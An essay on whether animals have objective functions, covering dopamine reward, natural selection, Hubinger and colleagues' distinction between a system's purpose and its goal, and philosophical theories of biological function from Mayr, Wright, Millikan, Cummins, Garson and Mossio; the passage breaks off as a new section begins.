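# Do biological systems have objective functions? Dopamine, natural selection and the evolution analogy in AI alignment

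## What is an objective function, and where could one be found in an animal?

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome or design a score, which some process then raises or lowers. Engineers write one down when they train a machine-learning system. Biologists and neuroscientists apply the idea to things nobody designed, such as natural selection and the dopamine system, a set of nerve cells that release dopamine and help animals learn from reward. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have used evolution as a model of AI training and humans as a model of the trained system. People disagree about whether an animal has an objective function and where it would be found.

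The disagreement often starts with the question of why sugar on the tongue triggers reward in the brain and chewing gravel does not. Suppose three people answer. Anna says that the dopamine system aims at survival, and sugar helps an animal survive. Boris replies that the dopamine system has no aim because its cells simply fire when their chemistry makes them fire, and that only evolution has an objective. Clara thinks that evolution has no objective either, and that all that happened is that some animals left descendants and others did not. The three seem to disagree about the same thing, but they have not agreed on what an objective would be.

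### The basic terms

The clearest case is the one in which somebody wrote the objective down. A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them step by step so that a score improves. Where lower is better, engineers call the score a cost, loss or error function, and Bunescu, in *Gradient Descent Algorithms*, treats these as names for the same thing. The procedure begins with a guess at the parameters w, changes them so that the score J(w) falls, and repeats until J falls no further. Gradient descent, the standard method, picks the change as follows:

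wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇J(wₜ)

Here ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which J rises most steeply, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If J(w) = (w − 3)² and the first guess is w = 0, the gradient is −6. With η = 0.1, the next guess is 0.6, and J drops from 9 to 5.76. Without a score like J, we couldn't call this change an improvement. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses this point to distinguish learning from other changes in a robot or an animal, such as wear and tear.

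Natural selection is harder to put in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two versions of the usual summary, written by the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970 and 1978. The later version has three conditions: individuals of a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and raise more pups, the pups also have longer legs, and so long legs spread. The conditions are a little rough. A population can meet all three and stay the same if selection keeps several variants in balance. It can also evolve when two variants leave equal numbers of offspring, if one breeds twice as fast. More importantly, Lewontin's conditions contain no score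 like the J in the update formula.

Biologists who want a score usually turn to fitness, the expected contribution of an organism or gene variant to later generations. A healthy wolf killed by lightning in its first year had high fitness even though it left no pups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares this to fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. Fitness is difficult to capture in an exact formula. If one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two, but over each pair of years the first lineage multiplies by four and the second by three. The philosopher Robert Brandon therefore subtracts a term for variance from the expected number of offspring, but he concedes that nobody can specify that term before examining the particular case.

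Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. A reward function is the rule that turns events into the reward signal, for instance one point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. The value of a situation is the total future reward that the learner can expect from it. In the standard formula, which Gershman also uses, later rewards count for less:

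V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

E stands for the expected amount, R for the reward in each successive situation, and γ for a discount factor of less than one. A corridor that leads to food gives no reward itself, but if the food is worth one point and lies three steps ahead, and γ is 0.9, the start of the corridor has a value of about 0.73.

Finally, a distribution shift is a change from the situations in which selection or training shaped a system to those in which it now acts. For example, humans evolved a taste for sugar in an environment with wild fruit and now live in one with shops full of sweets.

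### The bottle cap

A system produced by gradient descent or natural selection does not necessarily have the objective of the process that produced it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, which is what some process has optimised it to do, from its goal, if it has one, which is what the system itself optimises for. An optimiser, in their sense, internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A route planner that compares possible routes by driving time is an optimiser.

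A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The optimiser was the human designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Because this definition depends on the procedure running inside a system, nobody can identify an optimiser from its effects alone.

The example comes from Filan's 2018 blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against a looser definition, under which a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower if the system were missing or acted randomly. The cap might seem too simple to count, so Filan gave a liver as a second example. Without a working liver Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much further. The looser definition therefore implies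 that the liver is optimising the bank balance, which is absurd.

One reader of the post suggested judging optimisers by the range of circumstances in which they succeed. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow set of circumstances, whereas a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms would stay on even against people determined to remove it. Another reader held that optimisers exist only in the minds of the humans who anthropomorphise them. This reader argued that bubbles in boiling water grow, travel along a pressure gradient and split, much as bacteria do, and that we deny them agency only because we know the physics. Filan answered that one can understand a simple decision algorithm down to the physical level and still recognise it as optimisation. That seems right to me, but it leaves the definition of an optimiser open.

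Filan had hoped for a test that someone could apply to a program's source code before running it, but still knew of none when later reviewing the post. The definition in Hubinger and colleagues is therefore best taken as a stipulation. It is useful because it directs attention to the inside of the system.

### One macaque, one fig

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses inferring the brain's objective from its internal representations, from its reward systems, and from a catalogue of evolutionarily ancient objectives. Gershman doubts that any single "ultimate" objective, such as reproductive fitness, covers all intelligence. At least five things could be called an animal's objective function, and all of them are involved when a macaque sees a ripe fig, climbs to it and eats it.

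Part of the explanation lies in the past. We can suppose that, among the macaque's ancestors, those with a taste for sweet fruit took in more energy and left more descendants. The *selection criterion* is whatever determined which variants stayed in the population. As a first approximation, Hubinger and colleagues take it to be inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. The criterion is a fact about a long history of births and deaths, and the macaque's brain doesn't have to represent it.

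Then the sugar reaches the tongue, and reward follows. The rule that links the two is the *built-in reward function*, which is in the macaque's brain and not in the sugar. *Biomimetic alignment* illustrates this with a fish-like animal whose wiring happens to count swimming towards a bigger animal with sharp teeth as a reward. Its learning system would get better at doing so. Such wiring would not last because, as Gershman remarks, an animal that enjoys being eaten will not survive long. So selection constrains the reward function, but it is a separate process that filters lineages, while the reward function is a rule in a living brain.

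After the meal, the macaque's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, change slightly, so that it gets better at predicting sugar from the colour of a ripe fig. Here the objective is *the quantity that the learning rule improves*. In the standard model, that quantity is the accuracy of the animal's reward predictions. Learning improves it using the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Accuracy is distinct from reward, since a macaque that always expected no reward and never received any would predict perfectly.

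It is also surprisingly hard to say which quantity a learning rule improves. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the condition for a small change ΔW in the synapses W to lower a loss L:

∇L(W) · ΔW < 0

In words, the change must point at least partly downhill. But a step that goes downhill on one landscape also goes downhill on infinitely many others, just as a step north-east takes a walker both north and east. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that a learning rule fits a whole family of objectives, and that choosing one of them reflects the theorist's preferences. The brain may well have several learning objectives anyway. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that cost functions differ between brain areas and change over development. *Current State and Future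 Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a panel paper, considers it likely that different regions learn with objectives that sometimes compete.

Before any of this, the macaque saw the fig and chose a branch. If its brain represented the fig as something to reach and compared ways of reaching it, then the fig was a *represented goal*, and the macaque was for that moment an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. A represented goal can differ from what the reward function would score highly. A contributor to the online discussion *Human preferences as RL critic values* observes that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that it would still be wrong to say they prefer heroin. Goals can also be very short-lived. Gershman cites an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone squirt pretend toothpaste on one of two toy pigs and then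 cleaned that pig. Cleaning it was a goal that made sense only within the game.

Someone watching from the ground might say that the macaque is maximising its sugar intake. This is its *behavioural objective*, the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Hubinger and colleagues define it formally as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, would recover. They acknowledge that even a brick has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to do exactly what the brick does. Bredenberg and Savin give the same warning about brains. An objective of behaving as observed fits any behaviour without explaining it, so a useful objective has to be simple and still account for a lot. Watching one meal does little to narrow the choice, because maximising sugar, energy or figs would all fit what the observer saw.

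The differences show when the fruit changes. Suppose someone fills the fig with a sweetener that tastes like sugar but provides no energy, and that taste alone triggers the reward. The reward function still gives the fig the same score, the prediction of sweetness is still correct, and the macaque still reaches the fig it set out for. But the meal no longer adds to the macaque's energy supply, so it no longer helps its fitness in that way. The watcher who had decided that the behavioural objective was energy has to reconsider.

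### What Anna, Boris and Clara disagree about

Anna's claim is most plausible as a claim about the selection criterion. It does not require any dopamine cell to represent survival, only that the dopamine system exists because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. "Survival" is still imprecise, because a macaque that lives to a great age but has no offspring and does not help its relatives adds nothing to later generations.

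Boris takes her to be describing a represented goal, and he has good grounds for saying that a dopamine cell does not search through options for those that promote survival. But this does not rule out a reward function or a quantity that learning improves, and a neuroscientist could study both without mentioning aims. When he adds that only evolution has an objective, he is using "objective" to mean the selection criterion, which nothing represents either.

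Clara judges him by his own standard. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* similarly starts from the definition in Hubinger and colleagues and urges much more care in using evolution as an analogy for AI development. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not include one. Hubinger and colleagues still treat evolution as an optimiser, though they say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Filan calls evolution "sort of an optimisation process".

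Anna, Boris and Clara would therefore disagree less if each said which objective they meant, but some disagreements would remain. Anna thinks the dopamine system is *for* something today because of its history of selection, while Clara thinks that history gives it no present purpose. Boris thinks selection increases some quantity reliably enough for it to be called an objective, and Clara doubts that any such quantity exists.

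## Is it coherent to ask why a mechanism rewards some actions and not others?

Clara could go further and reject the sugar question itself. Someone can tell us how sugar triggers reward and why gravel fails to, she might argue, and after that there is nothing left to ask. In steps, her argument is:

1. To ask why a mechanism does something, as opposed to how, is to ask about its purpose.
2. A thing has a purpose only if someone gave it one.
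3. Nobody gave the brain's reward mechanism a purpose.
4. Therefore only the "how" question is left.

Her suspicion is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists common objections to purpose in biology, including that it attributes the action of a mind where there is none and that nobody can test it. Bigelow and Pargetter's *Functions* describes an eliminativist position, which assumes that functions, if there were any, would have to exist and have effects in the present. An anatomist who opens a heart finds muscle and valves, but no further property of being for pumping. Timing is also a problem, because the energy from a fig arrives after the reward, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. So "the brain rewards sugar because sugar gives energy" is false if it means that the coming energy produces the reward.

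Most people in this debate accept that nobody designed the brain. The trouble lies in the first two steps.

### More than one "why"

The evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961) pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" as well as "what for?". "How come?" is a question about history, and one can ask it without assuming any purpose.

Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August and flew south. He gave four causes for its departure and called them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. It has also inherited a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution. The days had shortened past a certain point, and a cold air mass with northerly winds had arrived that day. Mayr called the bird's response to day length and cold the *proximate*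 causes, because they act on this bird now. The winter food shortage and the genetic constitution are *ultimate* causes, which became part of the bird's make-up over thousands of generations of natural selection.

Mayr thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing which kind of cause each side meant. He quoted Jacques Loeb, who contrasted the older view that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land with the discovery that feeding them thyroid gland makes legs grow at any age, even in a tadpole too young to survive on land. The thyroid experiment shows what triggers leg growth, but not how frogs came to have a body that responds to thyroid hormone in this way. Boris similarly says that dopamine cells fire because their chemistry makes them fire, which is true but answers the proximate question. Fifty years later, *Cause and effect in biology revisited*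 reports that biologists still widely accept Mayr's account, with both good and bad results.

Mayr's view of purpose is nearly the reverse of Boris's. Boris said that evolution has an objective but the cells don't. Mayr held that a migrating bird acts purposefully, because a programme in its DNA controls its behaviour, and that natural selection does not, because it is a historical process. He meant "purposefully" in a modest sense that also applies to computers. But a computer's programme has a programmer, so Clara could reasonably ask what takes the programmer's place in the bird. Mayr's answer is natural selection, but he doesn't explain in detail how a history of selection could make something purposeful.

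Two years after Mayr's paper, Niko Tinbergen divided the study of animal behaviour into four questions: what causes a behaviour physiologically, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what its survival value is. The sugar question can be answered in each of these four ways.

The physiological answer is that sugar molecules, unlike gravel, fit receptors on the tongue, which send signals to the brain that reach the circuits controlling dopamine release. As for development, newborn babies already respond to sweetness with apparent pleasure, so the response does not depend on learning about fruit, although an animal later learns which fruits are sweet. Mayr draws a similar contrast between a young cowbird raised in a warbler's nest, which seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one, and a gosling, which inherits only a readiness to follow the first moving object it meets.

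The evolutionary answer is that the sweet receptors were inherited from earlier mammals. Cats share that ancestry, but one of the genes for the sweet receptor stopped working in their lineage, so they cannot taste sugar. The answer in terms of survival value is that sugar supplies energy and gravel does not. This answer holds for a macaque but not for a hen, which swallows grit to grind seeds in its gizzard.

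Clara's first step is therefore false, because some "why" questions ask about history. Her conclusion doesn't follow either, since a question about ancestry is neither about purpose nor about how the mechanism works today. But she may feel that we have changed the subject, because Anna claimed that the dopamine system is *for* something. Survival value alone does not establish that, since sugar could be useful to macaques today by luck.

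### How history could supply a function

What Anna needs is a connection between what a mechanism does and its being there. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed one in "Functions" (1973). On his formula, the function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart circulates blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are consequences of having a heart, so both meet condition (b). But hearts are there because they circulate blood, not because they thump, so only circulation meets condition (a).

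The difficulty is the word "because". Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, complained that Wright's "because" needs explaining as much as "function" does. Millikan (1989), on the other side of the debate, made a related objection in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Wright had denied that "because X does Z" means "because things like X did Z in the past", and Millikan could not see how hearts' present effects could cause them to be here now.

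The remedy is to explain the mechanism by what it did in the past. Millikan published such a theory in 1984, and Karen Neander independently developed one around the same time. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds the idea earlier, in three papers that the French philosopher Edmond Goblot wrote at the beginning of the twentieth century, although Goblot also counted intelligent design as a kind of selection.

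By Millikan's own rough definition, an item has a *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did. For Neander (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which philosophers call a selected effect. The standard formulation, as Buller gives it, also requires that selection at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because of that effect.

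Suppose, as before, that a taste for sweet fruit brought some of the macaque's ancestors more energy and so more descendants. If those ancestors had inherited a stronger reward response to sweetness than their rivals, and today's macaque has the response partly because of the energy it brought them, then a function of the response is to guide macaques towards energy-rich food. The energy from figs that other macaques ate long ago helps explain why this afternoon's fig is rewarding, but the energy from this afternoon's fig does not. Similarly, Mayr's warbler left because birds without the right response had starved in earlier winters, not because of the winter to come. Evidence could count against the claim about the macaque's response. If animals with the stronger response had taken in no more energy, or if the energy had made no difference to their offspring, guiding them towards energy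 would not be its function.

Anna can reject Clara's second step because a history of selection can give a mechanism a purpose without a purpose-giver, intention or foresight. Clara may reply that "purpose" means what somebody intended. Anna can then give up the word and ask about functions instead. Her question will still be different from "how does it work?" and will still have an answer.

### Accidents and malfunctions

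Cummins has several examples that cause trouble for the simpler view that a part's function is whatever good it does the organism. Heart sounds are good for us because doctors use them in diagnosis. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but nobody would call that its function in them. Selected-effects theorists count these benefits as accidents, because neither explains why we have hearts or adrenalin.

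The theory's other advantage is that it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart can have pumping as its function even if it is unable to pump. Millikan asks why we count it as a heart when it cannot do what we define hearts by. She answers that it descends from hearts that pumped, and that it exists because they did. Their history sets a standard that it can fail to meet. Resemblance to working hearts would not be enough to make it a heart, since a piece of driftwood can look very much like an oar without being one. Success need not be the usual outcome either. A mating display is for attracting a mate even if most performances fail to attract one.

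Addiction is a harder case than a diseased heart. Suppose a drug acts directly on the dopamine system and the animal learns to seek the drug. Boris can say that every cell is obeying its chemistry, as in the diseased heart. A selected-effects theorist can add that the reward response fails to do what it is for, because it now steers the animal towards something that did not benefit its ancestors. But the response may not be broken. At the first dose it may be working as it always has, in surroundings where that no longer helps, much like the response to the fig full of sweetener.

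Millikan gives a way to draw this line, because she argues that history also determines what counts as normal conditions for a mechanism. For a mouse called Amos, she argues, normal conditions have to be something like those in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them survive. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because then throwing all the other mice into outer space would make outer space normal for Amos. They can't be the best possible conditions either, because those would include a world without cats.

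The reward system's normal conditions did not include purified drugs, so the first dose is better described as an intact mechanism failing outside those conditions. But long use can change the brain's circuits. If an animal's reward system then responds poorly to food even when no drug is around, the comparison with a diseased heart becomes fair.

### Function without history

Cummins explained functions without appealing to history. Scientists often explain a complicated capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. An assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine has a simpler task and the line organises those tasks in the right order. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them we cite in explaining what the line can do. In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, if x can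 φ and the analysis correctly explains that capacity partly by citing x's ability to φ.

On this view the sugar question is coherent, but whoever asks it has to specify which capacity they want to explain. If we want to explain how macaques keep themselves fed, the reward mechanism contributes by responding to sugar and not to gravel, and that is its function. If we want to explain how an animal can become addicted, the same mechanism's function is to strengthen drug-seeking. The two answers are compatible. Investigators choose a capacity according to their interests, but those interests don't affect whether the mechanism contributes to it.

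Cummins recognised that this could let too many things count as functions. The circulatory system can make a throbbing noise at various speeds, and the heart's beating explains that capacity, so noise-making would seem to be a function of the heart. He replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving, because it explains a noise by citing slightly simpler noises. The interesting analyses explain something sophisticated by the organisation of parts that are much simpler and of a different type. He admitted that this makes the appropriateness of talking about functions a matter of degree, which may be "philosophically disappointing".

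Cummins also denied that a thing's function explains why it is there, except in artefacts. Suppose an ancient building collapses, a stone fragment lands upright in a mosaic, and local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Cummins thought hearts were similar. An animal has a heart because it inherited a genetic plan for one, and that plan came from mutation, which happens regardless of what hearts do. He argued that selection can "trim the set" of plans but cannot alter a plan.

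His point about mutation is correct, but Anna's question still makes sense. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* defends the opposing view that what a structure does can help explain its presence. The plans a newborn can inherit depend on which animals survived to breed, and that depended in part on what their hearts did. Cummins allows that selection could explain why a *sort* of organism with a given structure exists. This concession covers the sugar question, which is about macaques in general. Selection may add little if the question is instead why a particular macaque has the reward response, given that its parents passed it on.

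Cummins's account does not allow for malfunction. In his sense, a thing functions as a pump only if it can pump, so a heart that cannot pump does not have that function. Millikan also remarks that on his definition clouds arguably have the function of making rain, relative to the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose. She does not think this shows that he is wrong. She thinks he explained what it is for something to function *as* a rain-maker or a pump, while she is explaining what it is for something to have a purpose.

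Cummins's examples do show that biologists can explain a lot without her notion. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, an anatomist could still explain how their wings enable them to fly. Amundson and Lauder argue in *Function without purpose* that his concept is central to some research programmes in biology, even though philosophers were fast converging on the selective view. Many philosophers now accept both. That seems right here too, because a neuroscientist who asks what dopamine contributes to learning needs a different concept from one who asks whether addiction is a malfunction.

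### The duplicate and Dr Harvey

The best-known objection to the historical theory is a thought experiment in which scattered molecules happen to form an exact duplicate of you. The duplicate has something in its chest that pumps blood, and it scratches where it itches. But it has no ancestors and nobody made it, so on Millikan's theory its heart is not for pumping and its scratching has no purpose. Many people find this absurd, because it means that two things could be identical down to the last molecule and yet one could have a function that the other lacks.

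Millikan accepts the conclusion, "rather brazenly" in her words. She compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold and can deceive people who know what the word "gold" means. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever existed without the right kind of history. A complicated, self-maintaining structure is therefore excellent evidence of function, but it isn't what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red is excellent evidence that something is an acid but isn't what makes it one.

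People who share the original intuition may not be moved by this, but the duplicate loses little. A duplicate macaque would enjoy figs and learn where to find them, and a neuroscientist could describe its dopamine system in the same terms as any other macaque's. Cummins could assign the same functions to its parts, since his definition doesn't mention ancestors. The duplicate lacks only a history of past effects that would explain why the mechanism is present. If it had offspring and selection acted on them, the parts of its descendants could come to have proper functions.

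Another objection concerns William Harvey, who explained the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century. He knew that the function of the heart was to pump blood, but he knew nothing about natural selection. Wright, Ernest Nagel, Christopher Boorse, and Bigelow and Pargetter all objected that "function" therefore could not mean "the effect for which natural selection favoured it".

Millikan replies that she is giving a theoretical definition of "function", like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, rather than describing what people have in mind when they use the word. People recognised water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what makes something a function. Neander thinks the theory should not rest on a rejection of conceptual analysis, the attempt to spell out what a concept involves, because philosophers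 of science need such analysis. She can reply instead that the concept under analysis is the one biologists use today, so what Harvey had in mind does not decide the matter. Millikan's reply seems stronger to me because it also explains how Harvey could have been right about the heart.

### What a function does not include

Anna can therefore ask what the reward response is for, and on the historical theory she can get an answer that does not depend on anyone's interests. But she can't infer from a mechanism's function that the animal represents that function as a goal. The warbler's response to shortening days is plausibly for avoiding a winter without insects, which the bird does by leaving in August. To do this, it only has to respond to the shortening days and need not represent winter or starvation, just as a heart circulates blood without representing the circulation.

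A function also doesn't have to be a quantity that anything maximises. For a trait to have a function, selection needs only to have favoured it over the alternatives that existed at the time, and a better one may never have arisen. The heart's function is to pump blood, but a heart that always pumped as much blood as it could would be a bad heart. Similarly, even if the reward response to sugar has the function of guiding macaques to energy, it does not follow that their brains, or natural selection, maximise their energy intake.

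## Does only evolution give biological mechanisms their purposes?

Boris can accept that the reward response has a function and think that this supports his view. If the response has its function because of what happened to the macaque's ancestors, then evolution gave it that function, and he may suspect that evolution is the source of every purpose in an animal. But animals also do things that none of their ancestors did. Rats evolved without levers, yet a laboratory rat that pulls a lever for food pellets seems to do so for a purpose.

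### A habit without ancestors

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than the alternatives within a population. On the traditional theory, only reproducing more counts. Garson applies his theory to a rat in a box with a lever. At first the rat runs about, jumps and eventually pulls the lever, which releases a pellet. After a few more pellets, it pulls the lever often and does the other things less. Garson argues that lever-pulling has now acquired a new function, which is to produce the reward.

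He argues that anyone who accepts the traditional theory already has reason to accept his. People accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists and allows for malfunction. His theory does the same for the rat's habit. Pulling the lever also makes a click, but the rat did not keep pulling because of the click. The pellets explain why it pulls the lever and no longer jumps. If an injury leaves the rat too weak to move the lever, its pulling fails to do what it is for.

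Millikan also held that trial and error creates functions, because she regarded each of the rat's pulls as a copy of earlier pulls. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition outlasted the others in the rat's repertoire. In that case nothing was copied, and a theory that requires copying would have to deny that the habit has a function. He thinks nobody has given a good argument for requiring copying.

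Boris can reply with Millikan's idea of a *derived* proper function. Natural selection gave rats the capacity to learn, that capacity has the function of producing useful habits, and each habit gets its function from the capacity that produced it. Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes that derived functions might explain the functions of learned habits. Garson objects that this indirect explanation is unnecessary, but it is valuable to Boris because it traces those functions back to evolution.

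The two routes can give different answers. Rats will also work vigorously to stimulate dopamine neurons in their own midbrain. Garson notes that neuroscientists would generally regard this as a by-product of those neurons, not one of their functions. But the rat's habit of working for the stimulation outlasted other habits because it brought stimulation, so by Garson's definition bringing stimulation is the habit's function, even if it does the rat no good. On Boris's route, the habit has a derived function if the capacity to learn is for producing habits that bring reward, but not if it is for producing habits that help rats survive and breed.

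### Selection inside the brain

Garson's main example is the competition between synapses. Most neurons in a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that in kittens raised with one eye covered, most of these neurons came to respond only to the open eye, and stayed that way after the covered eye was opened. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both, which suggests that disuse alone doesn't explain the change. The researchers inferred that synapses from the two eyes compete for the same cells and that the active ones displace the idle ones.

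Garson argues that a synapse that survived this competition has the function of carrying visual information, because that is why it survived. On his account, it would have this function even if none of the kitten's ancestors had ever had an eye covered. He adds that the change is good for the kitten, since it makes sight in the open eye as sharp as possible.

Many changes in the brain do not fit this pattern, and neuroscientists disagree about how common synapse selection is. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another, whether or not any other connection loses out. Garson holds that this creates no new function and at most amplifies an old one. So when a macaque learns to predict sugar from the colour of a fig, on his theory the altered synapses gain a new function only if they displaced competitors. This is awkward, because two synapses could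 help the animal in the same way, yet only the one that displaced a rival would gain a function by doing so.

Some theorists think that brains contain copying as well as competition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) traces the idea to Gerald Edelman, who had worked on the immune system. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies more or less at random and multiplies those that fit an invader. Edelman proposed a similar process among groups of neurons, which he called "neural Darwinism". A more recent family of hypotheses, Darwinian neurodynamics, holds that the thing that multiplies can be a pattern of activity rather than a cell or a synapse. In one model, networks of simulated neurons produce patterns that stand for solutions to a problem, and the patterns for better solutions spread to neighbouring networks.

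If real brains did this, even someone who insisted on copying would have to accept that new functions arise during a lifetime. Boris could hardly credit these functions to evolution in his sense, because patterns would be selected for how well they solve a problem, not for how many offspring the animal leaves. Hamidi and Deacon admit that the mechanisms are hypothetical. The support for them is mostly models showing that they could work, and a similarity between the models' long standstills and those of people stuck on a problem, so the rat and the kitten are better evidence against Boris.

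### Rocks on a beach

Garson's theory may attribute functions to things that have none. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they better resist erosion by the waves. By his definition, the rocks' hardness therefore seems to have the function of resisting erosion, even though a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned.

His first answer was that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances. Rocks scattered on a beach do not form one, since each erodes at its own rate whatever happens to the others. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a real population each member affects many others, and he borrowed a way of measuring this:

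linkage = pairs that affect each other ÷ all possible pairs

A pyramid of ten rocks has 45 possible pairs, but only 18 touch, giving a linkage of 0.4. He suggested that a population might need a linkage above 0.5, though he admitted that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Synapses score much higher on this measure. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre of a rat, but two weeks later only one does, so one connection can succeed only if all the others fail.

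Critics soon gave examples of rocks with high linkage. Brandon Conley described rocks in a tumbler, and Peter Schulte described rocks crashing down a mountain. Garson has since conceded that his earlier reply did not work. In his revised definition, the members of a population are of the same type and affect one another's chances through their use of common resources. Two hungry mice racing for a pellet meet this condition, because the one that eats it leaves less for the other. If a mouse falls off a ledge and injures the one below, it harms that mouse without competing with it. Rocks in a tumbler are like the falling mouse, because they damage each other without using up anything the others need. The rat's habits presumably compete for its time and its limbs, although this stretches the word "resource" a little.

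The theory may need to be revised again. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the case of organisms that acquire functions through competition with other species. Garson's requirement that the members be of the same type is relevant to this case, but applying it requires a standard for how similar two competitors must be.

Needing this many repairs is a reason to doubt a definition, but the objection doesn't help Boris, because the traditional theory needs a further restriction too. Limiting functions to things that reproduce doesn't exclude all minerals. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo natural selection under certain conditions, since they grow, split and pass on their structure. Yet a crystal that fails to split hasn't malfunctioned. Whatever restriction excludes crystals may also exclude rocks.

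### The part and the body that maintains it

A more radical challenge to Boris does without selection altogether. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, complain that a function based on history tells us nothing about what a part contributes to the animal now. They start from a candle flame. Its heat vaporises the wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, so the flame helps to maintain the conditions that it needs to exist. Living things also maintain themselves, but they do it through many different parts, which they build and repair. On this *organisational account*, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

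1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation,
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and
3. the system produces different parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body going by pumping blood, the body keeps the heart going, and the body has other organs that do other things. A flame fails the third condition because everything in it contributes to a single structure, so its components have no functions. Oxygen fails the second because the macaque does not make it, even though it helps keep the macaque alive. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful but not functional. The sugar in a fig is useful in the same way, but the receptor that detects it has a function.

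The account also gives a function to the rat's habit of pulling the lever, whether or not the habit ever had a rival, because the habit feeds the rat and the living rat sustains the habit. Working for brain stimulation has no function on this account because it does nothing to maintain the rat, whereas it does have one under Garson's definition. Even the heart of the duplicate made of scattered molecules would have a function once heart and body were maintaining each other.

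On Mossio and colleagues' account, some effects that the historical theory treats as accidents are functions. Where doctors listen to hearts, for example, the sound can help to keep a patient alive, and Mossio and colleagues accept that it might then have a secondary function. Malfunction is also harder to explain, because a heart that has stopped pumping no longer meets the first condition. They have to judge it by what hearts contribute in organisms of the same class.

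Reproduction is the hardest case for theories that define a trait's function by how it helps maintain the organism that produces it. Semen does not help maintain the male that produces it. It helps create offspring, but the offspring did not produce it. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues conceded that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual. They suggested that such traits might have functions in some larger system, such as a line of descent or an ecosystem, but they had not worked out a theory of these systems. Craig Delancey had proposed a separate definition for functions that cross generations.

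Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) argue against the split in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*. They observe that an animal replaces its matter and changes its shape as it grows, yet we still count it as one self-maintaining system because each stage passes its organisation to the next through a material connection. Reproduction does the same, since parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. On their account, parent and offspring therefore make up one organisation that lasts longer than either, and semen helps to maintain the organisation that produces it.

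This is ingenious, but a mother and her daughter can live side by side for years, and one can die while the other lives on. Saborido and colleagues call the choice between the individual and the pair a question of "zooming", which depends on what one wants to explain. That is a problem for a theory that was supposed to find functions in the organism itself. For example, a macaque's reward for eating has a function at the scale of one life, but its reward for mating has one only if we treat parent and offspring as a single system.

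### What the whole animal is after

A whole animal can also have goals, and these may differ from the purposes of its parts.

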